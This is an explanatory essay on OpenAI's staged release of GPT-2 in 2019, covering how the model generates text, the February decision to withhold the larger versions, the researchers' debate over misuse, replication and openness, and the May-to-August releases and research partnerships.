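# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and what the nine-month delay achieved

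## GPT-2, open release before 2019, and what a delay could achieve

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. It published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed in steps, and the full model came out on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement. Researchers disagreed from the start about whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a break with open research, and whether withholding it could accomplish much when other groups could build the same thing.

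### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a word or part of one, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the developer feeds in real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

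A trained model's parameters, called its weights, are stored in a file. Most of the argument over GPT-2 is about this file. Anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines for any purpose, and the developer cannot take it back. At four bytes per parameter, the full model's weights take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to give it a particular style or task. This costs far less than the original training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews and could then generate a review to match a chosen star rating.

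The model only assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a separate rule, the sampling method, chooses among them. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry left the harbour at", and the model gives *dawn* 50%, *noon* 20%, *midnight* 10% and *six* 8%. The remaining 12% is spread over some fifty thousand other tokens, a few of them sensible and most absurd.

Always choosing the most likely option works badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 the opening of a news story about talking unicorns and searched for the most probable continuation. The output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Drawing at random from the full list has the opposite problem, because it picks too many unlikely words. The same unicorn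 story, continued by this method, contained the quotation "Lunch, marge." In the ferry example, about one draw in eight lands among the leftover tokens, and a few such words are enough to make a paragraph incoherent.

Three methods sit between these extremes:

- Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number *t* before turning them into probabilities. A value below 1 favours the likely words. At *t* = 0.5 the effect is to square every probability and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
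- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* likeliest words, discards the rest and rescales.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of likeliest words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales.

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Nucleus, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dawn | 50% | 82% | 71% | 62.5% |
| noon | 20% | 13% | 29% | 25% |
| midnight | 10% | 3% | 0 | 12.5% |
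| six | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 12% | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no single *k* suits every sentence. A small *k* makes the text bland after "She bought a", where hundreds of words are reasonable, while a large *k* allows dozens of wrong answers after "The capital of France is", where only one word is. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of candidate words to the model's confidence. Lowering the temperature makes absurd words rarer but never removes them, and the text loses variety.

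OpenAI produced its February samples with top-k sampling. Nucleus sampling appeared in April, and anyone who had already downloaded the small GPT-2 could use it to get better text without changing the model's parameters. So other people can keep improving a model's output after its developer has assessed the risk on release day.

### What GPT-2 could and could not do

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, describes the training text. The researchers wanted variety without the gibberish that fills raw copies of the web, so they relied on users of the discussion site Reddit to filter it. They collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40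 gigabytes of text.

OpenAI trained four models of the same design on this collection, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters. Older sources list the three smallest as having 117 million, 345 million and 762 million, but OpenAI later noted on its code page that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The name GPT-2 at first meant only the largest model, but people soon used it for all four.

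GPT-2 was novel because a single model, trained only to predict the next word, did passably at tasks it hadn't been trained for. The full model beat the previous best results on seven of eight datasets that researchers use to test word prediction. In one of these tests, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires using a long stretch of context. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with the previous record of 59%. People score above 95%.

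GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50%. Its open-ended prose was impressive, but OpenAI reported that a good sample took a few tries, that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-2 could lose its subject within a page, whereas models in 2026 work for hours on software and research problems.

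These failures did not rule out misuse, since someone who wants a thousand fake product reviews needs text that is fluent, even if it is false. Performance also rose steadily with model size on almost every test, which gave OpenAI a reason to treat the four versions as four levels of risk.

### Publishing habits before GPT-2

Language researchers in 2018 expected a laboratory to publish a model's weights along with its paper. The leading example is BERT, which Google described in October 2018. Within weeks, Google let anyone download the weights, including those of the largest version. Researchers who could not have afforded the training built their own systems on BERT and checked Google's results. OpenAI had also released the weights of the first GPT with its paper in June 2018.

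Radford and colleagues noted that their smallest model was equivalent in size to the first GPT, and their second smallest to the largest BERT. In February 2019, OpenAI released the smallest, having already published a model of that size, and withheld the second smallest, although Google had been giving away a model just as large for months. Size was a rough guide to danger, though. GPT-2 is designed to write long passages, whereas BERT is awkward for this because it fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

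OpenAI borrowed a different practice from computer security, calling its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In responsible disclosure, researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's software tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. The practice was old by 2019. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, had adopted a fixed deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline, whether or not a repair exists, but active attacks can bring publication forward, and a flaw that requires changes to a common standard can delay it. CERT/CC explains that it sets a deadline because people who find flaws and see no prospect of orderly publication tend to publish on their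 own to force the maker to act.

Coordinated disclosure fits software flaws better than it fits language models. CERT/CC defines it as reducing the attacker's advantage while someone mitigates the flaw. In software, someone can repair the flaw, and once users install the repair, the published details lose most of their value to attackers. No developer can fix the public's readiness to believe fluent text. Detection tools, moderators and warier readers can help, but they never amount to a complete fix, so there is no obvious date to end the delay. In February, OpenAI set no end date and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

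Two documents from 2018 had already raised the possibility of limiting publication for safety reasons. In February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, warned of automated phishing and disinformation. It urged researchers to consider assessing risks before publication and to experiment with sharing some work only with selected groups. Brundage had joined OpenAI by the time of GPT-2, and he and two of his co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were among the seven people who signed the announcement. The second document was the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the laboratory's principles published in April. In February 2019, OpenAI quoted the Charter's statement that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The decision about GPT-2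 was therefore less sudden than it seemed to outsiders, but neither document contained a test for when a model is too risky to publish, and OpenAI had to improvise one.

### Five possible gains, and their price

The most direct effect of a delay is to keep a model away from people who can't build one themselves. That group includes most people and most spammers, but not governments or large companies. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own review of the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) expected the staged release to affect mainly would-be abusers with low or moderate skill.

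A delay can also let the developer release a small version, watch what people do with it, and use the findings to decide whether to release the next size up. This only works for misuse that somebody can see. Solaiman and colleagues could read public forums, but they conceded that the activities of states and sophisticated criminals were much harder to observe. A few months without visible misuse of a small model are therefore weak evidence about the risk of releasing a larger one.

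A delay also gives people time to build defences, such as programs that recognise machine-written text, or to learn to mistrust what they read. The delay helps in this way only if some useful defence is in place by the day of full release.

The remaining two gains have little to do with GPT-2 itself. By holding back a model and accepting criticism for it, a laboratory might persuade others to be similarly cautious and so start a publication norm. It can also practise a procedure (partner agreements, risk reviews, a timetable) on a modestly capable model, so that the procedure is ready for a more dangerous model. OpenAI relied on this last argument in November. Other groups had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, provided that someone uses what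 was learned.

But withholding a model also hinders research and delays useful applications. Without the weights, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about the model's abilities or dangers, or look for problems the developer missed. Sharing the model with selected partners reduces the harm but creates a privileged group. Solaiman and colleagues described extensive negotiations that ended in four partnerships, found no standard agreement that would fit everyone, and worried about fairness to researchers with little computing power. Developers can also easily overlook the effect on defences. People who build detectors need machine-written text to work on, and preferably the model itself, so withholding it can slow the defences that the delay is supposed to allow time for.

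### Counting only what the delay changed

The delay's effect is the difference between 2019 as it happened and a 2019 in which OpenAI released the full model in February. OpenAI published the paper describing GPT-2 that month, so other groups had the method in both cases.

Suppose a developer withholds a model for nine months, and another group publishes a copy of similar quality after four. People who could not build the model themselves go without it for four months, and the last five months of the delay make no difference to their access. The important figure is the lead time, the period from the announcement until anyone can download a comparable model. A copy that stays inside a company does not end this period. In August 2019 OpenAI mentioned conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release at the full size.

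The same arithmetic applies to defences. Suppose a good detector takes six months to build. Immediate release leaves a six-month gap in which the public faces the model without a detector. With a nine-month delay and no copy, the detector is ready before the model is released, so there is no gap. If a copy appears after four months, the gap is two months, and the delay has saved four. Now suppose the detector takes eight months because its builders don't have the weights. The gap grows to four months and the delay saves only two, and if the detector takes ten months, the delay saves nothing.

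A lab that delays a release can only partly predict whether a copy will appear early. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement they did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and that even later they largely failed to find out how far other groups had got. OpenAI therefore chose the length of its delay without knowing how soon a similar system would appear, which would determine most of the delay's value.

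A copy of the model after four months does not undo the delay's effect on norms and practice, because other laboratories can keep habits they have already picked up. But that effect is harder to attribute to the delay, because a company that later keeps its weights private may be following OpenAI's 2019 example or may simply want to charge for access.

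## February 2019: OpenAI withholds the model and researchers argue over it

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a blog post, a technical paper, the weights of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the code for sampling text from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and the training text. OpenAI said it did so because it feared people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

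The line between public and private material was a little blurred. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, notes that the public code included some of what a person needs to train a model as well as run one. The licence allowed almost any use of the small model, with a request that users behave responsibly and label its output. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this.

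OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called withholding the model an experiment. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It also asked governments to track the abilities and spread of AI systems. It did not say what it would have to learn before its six-month review to change its mind.

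### How OpenAI reached the decision

A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described how worry grew within OpenAI. Staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018 and asked one another whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for colleagues, noting which had come out on the first try, and more of them became alarmed.

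Cameron also gave two reasons that had little to do with how dangerous GPT-2 was. One was symbolic: he thought AI researchers had to start changing their publication norms while the change still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when it mattered. The other was that he wanted OpenAI to frame the subject before Google, which he expected to release its work in the ordinary way. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its possible uses.

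In about 2020 he was recalling a controversial decision, so his account may be tidier than the events were. Still, it suggests that OpenAI judged the danger largely by its staff's reactions to trying the model, and that OpenAI might have wanted to withhold something around this time even if the evidence of danger was thin.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, though many people remember OpenAI describing the model that way. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes the email that OpenAI sent to journalists beforehand, and its passage on withholding the model is the same as the announcement's. According to The Next Web, OpenAI explained that it hadn't meant to describe this particular model as a known danger, but that it couldn't rule the danger out and was concerned about text generators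 in general.

The headlines left out the uncertainty and presented a possible danger as an established one. One example is *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (Robitzski, 2019), a story from the science site Futurism that the World Economic Forum republished. By November, headlines were attributing the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI itself, as in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*, which repeats a headline from The Verge. This suggests that the phrase came from the press, although OpenAI really was withholding a model for fear of misuse.

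OpenAI's handling of the press made this more likely. It briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their stories all came out together. The Next Web called this normal practice but objected to OpenAI's email, half of which described one system while the other half discussed the ethics of releasing such systems at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that he knew of no outside researcher who had seen the model.

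Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the company's reasoning on the day of the announcement, in an interview for episode #54 of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He compared OpenAI to a lawn-mower company that opens its publicity by saying that the mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said journalists thought AI's harms got too little coverage, so OpenAI would tell them about the harms and see whether a better discussion followed. Much of the argument that followed was about headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", which EFF cited. But several careful essays also appeared on both sides, and most of the serious arguments about GPT-2 were in print within weeks.

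### OpenAI's argument in four premises

OpenAI never set its case out step by step, but its post and its employees' interviews rely on four claims:

1. The full model makes deceptive text cheaper to produce in quantity.
2. Releasing the weights would hand this ability to people who could not build such a model themselves.
3. A delay gives everyone else time to prepare.
4. The loss to research and to useful applications is small enough to accept.

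The delay protects anyone only if the first three are all true, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if the fourth is true as well. Cameron's symbolic argument and the case for practising on a modest model don't depend on the first three.

OpenAI's staff also stressed that wrongly releasing the model would be harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from The Verge, quotes Miles Brundage of OpenAI calling full release "irreversible". A laboratory can end a delay at any time. This difference is a good reason to wait when the risks are uncertain, though it becomes a weaker one as the drawbacks of waiting add up.

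### Had anyone shown a danger?

EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks and nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, examined the samples in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, an online AI magazine he helped edit. He pointed out that in OpenAI's unicorn sample the animals have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next, and that their discovery is news in the prompt but two centuries old by the third sentence. A prompt about English-speaking unicorns also makes the model look better, because nonsense fits the subject. Zhang concluded that no malicious person could directly use any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

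Zhang softened part of this after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. In a correction, he wrote that the raw output was much closer in quality to the chosen stories.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that long, consistent stories were the wrong test. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. His example was the many fake comments urging the American communications regulator to end net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Those comments were easy to recognise because nearly all followed the same few templates. GPT-2 could word each one differently, and a two-sentence comment has little room for contradictions. Zelikman thought fake news also needed little consistency, since it only has to roughly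 repeat the headline's claim.

Zelikman had the better idea of what a propagandist needs, but Zhang and EFF were right about the evidence. In February nobody had published a test of whether readers believed GPT-2's text, or of how much work it saved. The work saved depends on the number of tries, and OpenAI itself reported that a good sample took a few. If a propagandist needs three tries to get a usable comment and spends ten seconds judging each one, the comment takes thirty seconds instead of perhaps two minutes by hand, which saves three-quarters of the labour. If the comment has to make one specific point and takes twenty tries, writing it by hand is quicker. The first premise could therefore be true for vague expressions of support but not for detailed propaganda.

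Researchers disagreed partly over how large an advance GPT-2 was. Shevlane quotes a researcher who tweeted sarcastically that OpenAI's perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word, and a score of 10 means it was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 had lowered the record on the Wikipedia test only from 18.3 to 17.5. Zelikman preferred LAMBADA, the last-word test, on which GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6 and people score between 1 and 2. He took this as evidence that GPT-2 was much better at keeping track of a long text. Both sets of figures are accurate, but neither test measures how well the model's writing deceives people.

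Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the sceptical case jokingly on Twitter, asking whether we should stop making babies, since every new human can potentially spread fake news too. His comparison leaves out how much text each can produce. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage said GPT-2 impressed him partly because it wrote coherent text faster, and in greater volume, than any person could.

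The underlying disagreement was about who had to prove what. According to VentureBeat, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. They wanted some assurance of safety before release, whereas the critics wanted evidence of danger before anyone broke with normal practice. There was little evidence of either kind, so most people's positions depended on which side they thought had to prove its case.

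### Copying, and whom a delay would stop

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said on a panel that withholding the model would do little to stop malicious people, because they could already learn how to build one from the paper and the post. Shevlane quotes a blogger who found the work "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research and wondered what withholding it could achieve. An assistant professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

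In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods that GPT-2 built on. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take ten times the work, or eighty processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait could instead buy eight consumer graphics cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train for ten months.

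Howard concluded that a copy would take at least a couple of months. Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, expected one online within a few months. Even before the first replication attempts that summer, informed people on both sides broadly agreed on the likely lead time. They disagreed about how much a delay of a few months would help, which depends on who one worries will misuse the model.

Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government expanding its existing disinformation campaigns, and $100,000 would not stop a government. Zelikman conceded that the states and large corporations that could gain most from such a model were also the ones able to build it. On this view, withholding the model shuts out students and small companies without hindering the most capable abusers.

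OpenAI's best answer was the history of deepfakes, images and videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's. Clark had made the comparison in an interview with The Verge. Programmers released the face-swapping code openly, and individuals around the world soon used it to make, among other things, pornography of people who had not consented. Many of these users could never have written the software themselves. This history makes the second premise plausible for trolls and small-time fraudsters, but it doesn't answer Howard's point about governments.

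### Photoshop and the value of time

Zhang had a more fundamental objection to secrecy. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Zhang argued that governments have to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas knowing about photo editing makes people harder to fool. Stalin's officials could remove his executed enemies from photographs and be believed because few people at the time knew that photographs could be altered. Decades later, anyone could use Photoshop, but Zhang saw little harm in that because everyone knew it. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way, and wanted that to happen as soon as possible.

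This is a good argument for telling the public what language models can do, but a weaker one for releasing the weights, because OpenAI had already told the public in its announcement. Zhang answered that open models reach people who never read research blogs. He mentioned thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of machine-made portraits that became popular with a general audience, and a generated picture that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. People may learn more from playing with a program than from reading about it, but OpenAI could have offered a public demonstration on its own servers without releasing the weights.

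Zelikman doubted that Photoshop was the right precedent. People mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words, so a reader who distrusts a picture can fall back on written accounts. A reader who distrusts written accounts has less to fall back on. He went through the ways in which people might adapt and found a price attached to each:

- Websites could verify that every account belongs to a person, which threatens anonymity. Only about 0.1% of Twitter's users had verified accounts at the time.
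- People could read only those they already trust. This hardens echo chambers, and it makes an open forum impossible.
- People could write longer posts, which GPT-2 found harder to imitate. Few want to write an essay each time they comment, and better models would soon catch up.

The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang would accept a short delay between paper and code for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and urged OpenAI to name a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman said he would probably have favoured a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He did not, and thought a flat refusal to release the model would do more to get their attention.

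EFF argued that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risk, which would only grow as powerful institutions built their own versions. It rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure because nobody could repair the flaw and OpenAI had set no release date. Howard drew the opposite lesson from computer security. He thought releasing such a tool without warning was like a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anybody has had time to prepare, and he was reluctant to make that normal in AI.

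EFF overstated its case, because some defences do not involve reading the text. Zelikman mentioned that Google's reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated accounts, was moving towards checks on a visitor's identity and behaviour. A website could adopt such checks during a delay without access to GPT-2.

Withholding the model hinders other defences. Howard thought the only practical protection against a disinformation campaign was to use the same kind of model to recognise and answer it, and that this would work better with many people involved. If he was right, that counts against the third premise. Whether he was right depends largely on how well detectors work, which researchers tested later in the year.

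### What researchers lost

Critics most often objected that they could no longer check OpenAI's results. Zhang argued that OpenAI's reputation rested on years of open work, and that a field which takes results on trust will sooner or later trust the wrong laboratory, though he did not suspect OpenAI of dishonesty. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not compared the full GPT-2 with BERT after fine-tuning both on the same task, so outsiders could not tell whether GPT-2 was better for ordinary research purposes.

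EFF considered it especially perverse that outsiders could not study the danger either. Shevlane found that many researchers saw GPT-2's safety as a research question, and so as theirs to answer, and resented that reporters had known about the work before they did. One doctoral student told him that the field discovers what a model can really do through open release. The student then laughed at the flaw in this approach, which is that everyone already has the model by the time researchers establish that people can misuse it.

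Withholding the model also kept people from starting work that depended on it. EFF pointed out that BERT, less than half a year old, had already led to a flood of new research. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, told Zelikman that it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2, although he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far. The loss was narrower than the comparison with BERT suggests, because researchers who wanted a model to classify documents or answer questions still had BERT. The people who lost most were those who wanted to generate text or study generated text.

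Withholding the model also hurt some researchers more than others. According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that it hurts students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to computing power. Most university groups could not afford Howard's $100,000, which was a small sum to Google. EFF feared that if a respected non-profit made secrecy acceptable, companies might publish less in the long term, and research could come to resemble an arms race between them. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their data and code to themselves, and the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to publish. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported the popular version of this complaint, that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI".

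Several people suggested limited access as a compromise. EFF wanted OpenAI to give at least academic researchers the full model. Zelikman favoured giving some non-profit institutions access under contract for specified research. Askell and Brundage said OpenAI had considered a programme for vetted partners, and OpenAI set one up in May. Such access would answer many of the complaints about verification and studying the risks. It would do less for students without institutional backing or people who want to try an idea without first writing a proposal.

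### The charge of publicity-seeking

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt and fear-mongering. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* also records complaints about self-promotion. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by the researcher Ryan Lowe, describes the theory that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew newspapers would cover a dangerous AI more eagerly than a good one. Lowe noted that OpenAI clearly cared about public recognition and had sought out journalists, since it would not otherwise have given them access to GPT-2.

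OpenAI's staff did want attention. Clark said so in his lawn mower remark, and Cameron wanted to frame the subject before Google did. They said they wanted attention for the risks and for publication norms, but the same headlines also made OpenAI famous, and outsiders cannot separate the wish to publicize those issues from a wish for fame. Shevlane points out that any laboratory in this position has the same difficulty. A powerful new ability deserves scientific credit as well as concern, so a laboratory that warns about its own model always sounds as if it is boasting.

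In the 80,000 Hours interview, Askell defended OpenAI on the grounds that it had been honest. Brundage said in the same conversation that researchers had often kept models and code to themselves. OpenAI differed by giving misuse as its reason and inviting debate, when it could have avoided criticism by saying nothing.

Researchers who suspect a stunt have little reason to follow OpenAI's example, so the motive matters for the norm OpenAI hoped to start, though not for whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

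### What later events could settle

Some of these disputes were really predictions, and most of the evidence on them came later in 2019 or afterwards.

| Claim in early 2019 | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy will appear within a few months | Howard, Zelikman | The date when anyone could download a comparable model |
| The output is too poor to misuse | Zhang | Experiments on readers, and recorded cases of misuse |
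| Defenders need the model | Howard, EFF | Detectors built with and without the full model |
| People will learn to distrust synthetic text | Zhang | Whether readers became more sceptical, and whether they still believed true reports |
| Other laboratories will publish less | EFF | Later releases, if their reasons can be known |

The dispute over the burden of proof is different because it depends on how much harm to research a person will accept to avoid a harm that may never happen. Fairness also involves weighing harms. Even if the delay prevented some fraud, someone could reasonably object that it had disadvantaged students and poorer universities. EFF and OpenAI also differed over who should decide. EFF was not convinced that any single organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively, and wanted independent researchers and policy experts to agree on a process first.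 OpenAI was closer to the view that somebody had to go first or the discussion would never start.

In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a body in which companies and non-profits discuss the effects of AI, held a dinner for researchers and managers. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research* that the GPT-2 decision inspired it. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and debated whether it should publish some risky research. According to Shevlane, they could not agree on whether such reviews should look for malicious uses. But one guest, a manager who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left intending to find out whether to add a check for malicious uses.

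## May to November 2019: how the staged release was run

In its February announcement, OpenAI said it would discuss the matter further in six months but did not mention stages. Eleven weeks later, at the start of May, it added an "interim update" to the post, released the 355-million-parameter version and said it would use two methods to publish GPT-2 from then on. The first was staged release, in which larger versions follow smaller ones, with time between them to study the effects. The second was partnership, in which selected researchers would get the two largest versions early.

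Observers took this as a change of mind. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said OpenAI had revised its stance. *#13*, an issue of the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed, said OpenAI had "changed course" and praised it for responding to criticism. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", but it had announced that plan only in May, so the first eleven weeks were not designed as a period of observation.

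| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with the model | OpenAI's main stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for sampling text | A much smaller model lets researchers experiment |
| Start of May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a first analysis of detection | Much less risk than the full model, and many groups could already build one |
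| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report, model-sharing agreement | No malicious use found, several good uses found |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's output | Hardly more convincing than the August model, no strong evidence of misuse, useful for detection |

### May: a larger model and two million samples

OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million-parameter model. It had looked at how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human work that took. It had considered how soon other groups might publish copies, what people were doing with the small model, and what experts suspected others were doing out of sight. It also considered demonstrations of possible harm, such as its own generator of fake reviews, the demand for good uses, and outside advice. OpenAI said it was still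 unsure about some of these factors, and it gave no weights or thresholds, so nobody could have used the list to predict the release or to show afterwards that it was a mistake.

OpenAI was most definite about other groups' ability to copy the model. It believed that training one as capable as the 355-million-parameter version was "well within the reach of many actors already". That is a sensible reason to stop withholding a model, but the delay was still working against spammers who could not train one themselves. When OpenAI released the model in May because more capable groups could build their own, those spammers could download it.

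The samples released in May might have been more useful to researchers than the model. OpenAI published about two million texts, with about 250,000 for each combination of four model sizes and two sampling methods (with and without top-k sampling). A quarter of them came from the full model, which almost nobody outside OpenAI could run. Critics had complained in February that people who build detectors need machine-written text to work on, and these samples gave them plenty.

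Researchers could not use a fixed collection of samples to test what happens when someone fine-tunes the full model on a new subject or changes the sampling method, which are two obvious ways to evade a detector, so they still needed the weights. But OpenAI could have published the samples in February without letting anyone generate more, and the three months without them were an avoidable loss to the people working on defences.

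OpenAI had offered the public no way to try the larger models. In May, an outsider, Adam King, launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type an opening and have a released version of GPT-2 continue it. The site provided roughly the public education that Zhang had wanted in February, and it needed only a medium-sized model to do so.

### August: half the full size

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, 187 days after the announcement and about when it had promised to return to the subject. It published the first version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues at the same time. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had looked for attempts at malicious use and found none, while people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and build systems that answer medical questions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2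 language model* also mentions help for writers and better chatbots as possible benefits.

The other evidence OpenAI presented that day supported waiting. Its partners at Cornell had found that readers believed GPT-2's news articles almost as often as real ones, and its own tests suggested that detectors were not accurate enough to rely on. OpenAI wrote that the research on persuasion made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It still released the larger model, so the decision depended heavily on not having seen misuse.

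OpenAI planned to release the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan. This was the closest it came to a stopping rule, and it did not say how serious the misuse would have to be or what a partner would have to find. Partners had already found that GPT-2 could fool readers, and OpenAI had still gone ahead with the August release.

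### The four partners and their contract

In May, OpenAI had invited researchers working on detection, bias and publication norms to get in touch. By August it had four partners, all with access to the full model as well as the 774-million-parameter one:

- Cornell University studied how easily disinformation written by a language model fools people.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2, through its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism.
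- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", tests for prejudice in what the model writes.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned it on a specialised subject, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.

All four partnerships studied harms or defences, so OpenAI could not learn from them what students, companies or other researchers lost by waiting.

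OpenAI published its non-commercial sharing agreement in August for other laboratories to use. The agreement let partners use the model only for approved purposes. This was an understandable way to prevent other uses of the weights, but it meant that partners had to choose their research questions in advance. A team approved to study bias that found something alarming about phishing would have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate it.

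Partners also had to report on their work every four weeks, so OpenAI could learn from the research while OpenAI was still deciding about the next release. This was much of the reason for having partners. OpenAI also heard about awkward results long before anyone else and could comment on them while the work was still going on.

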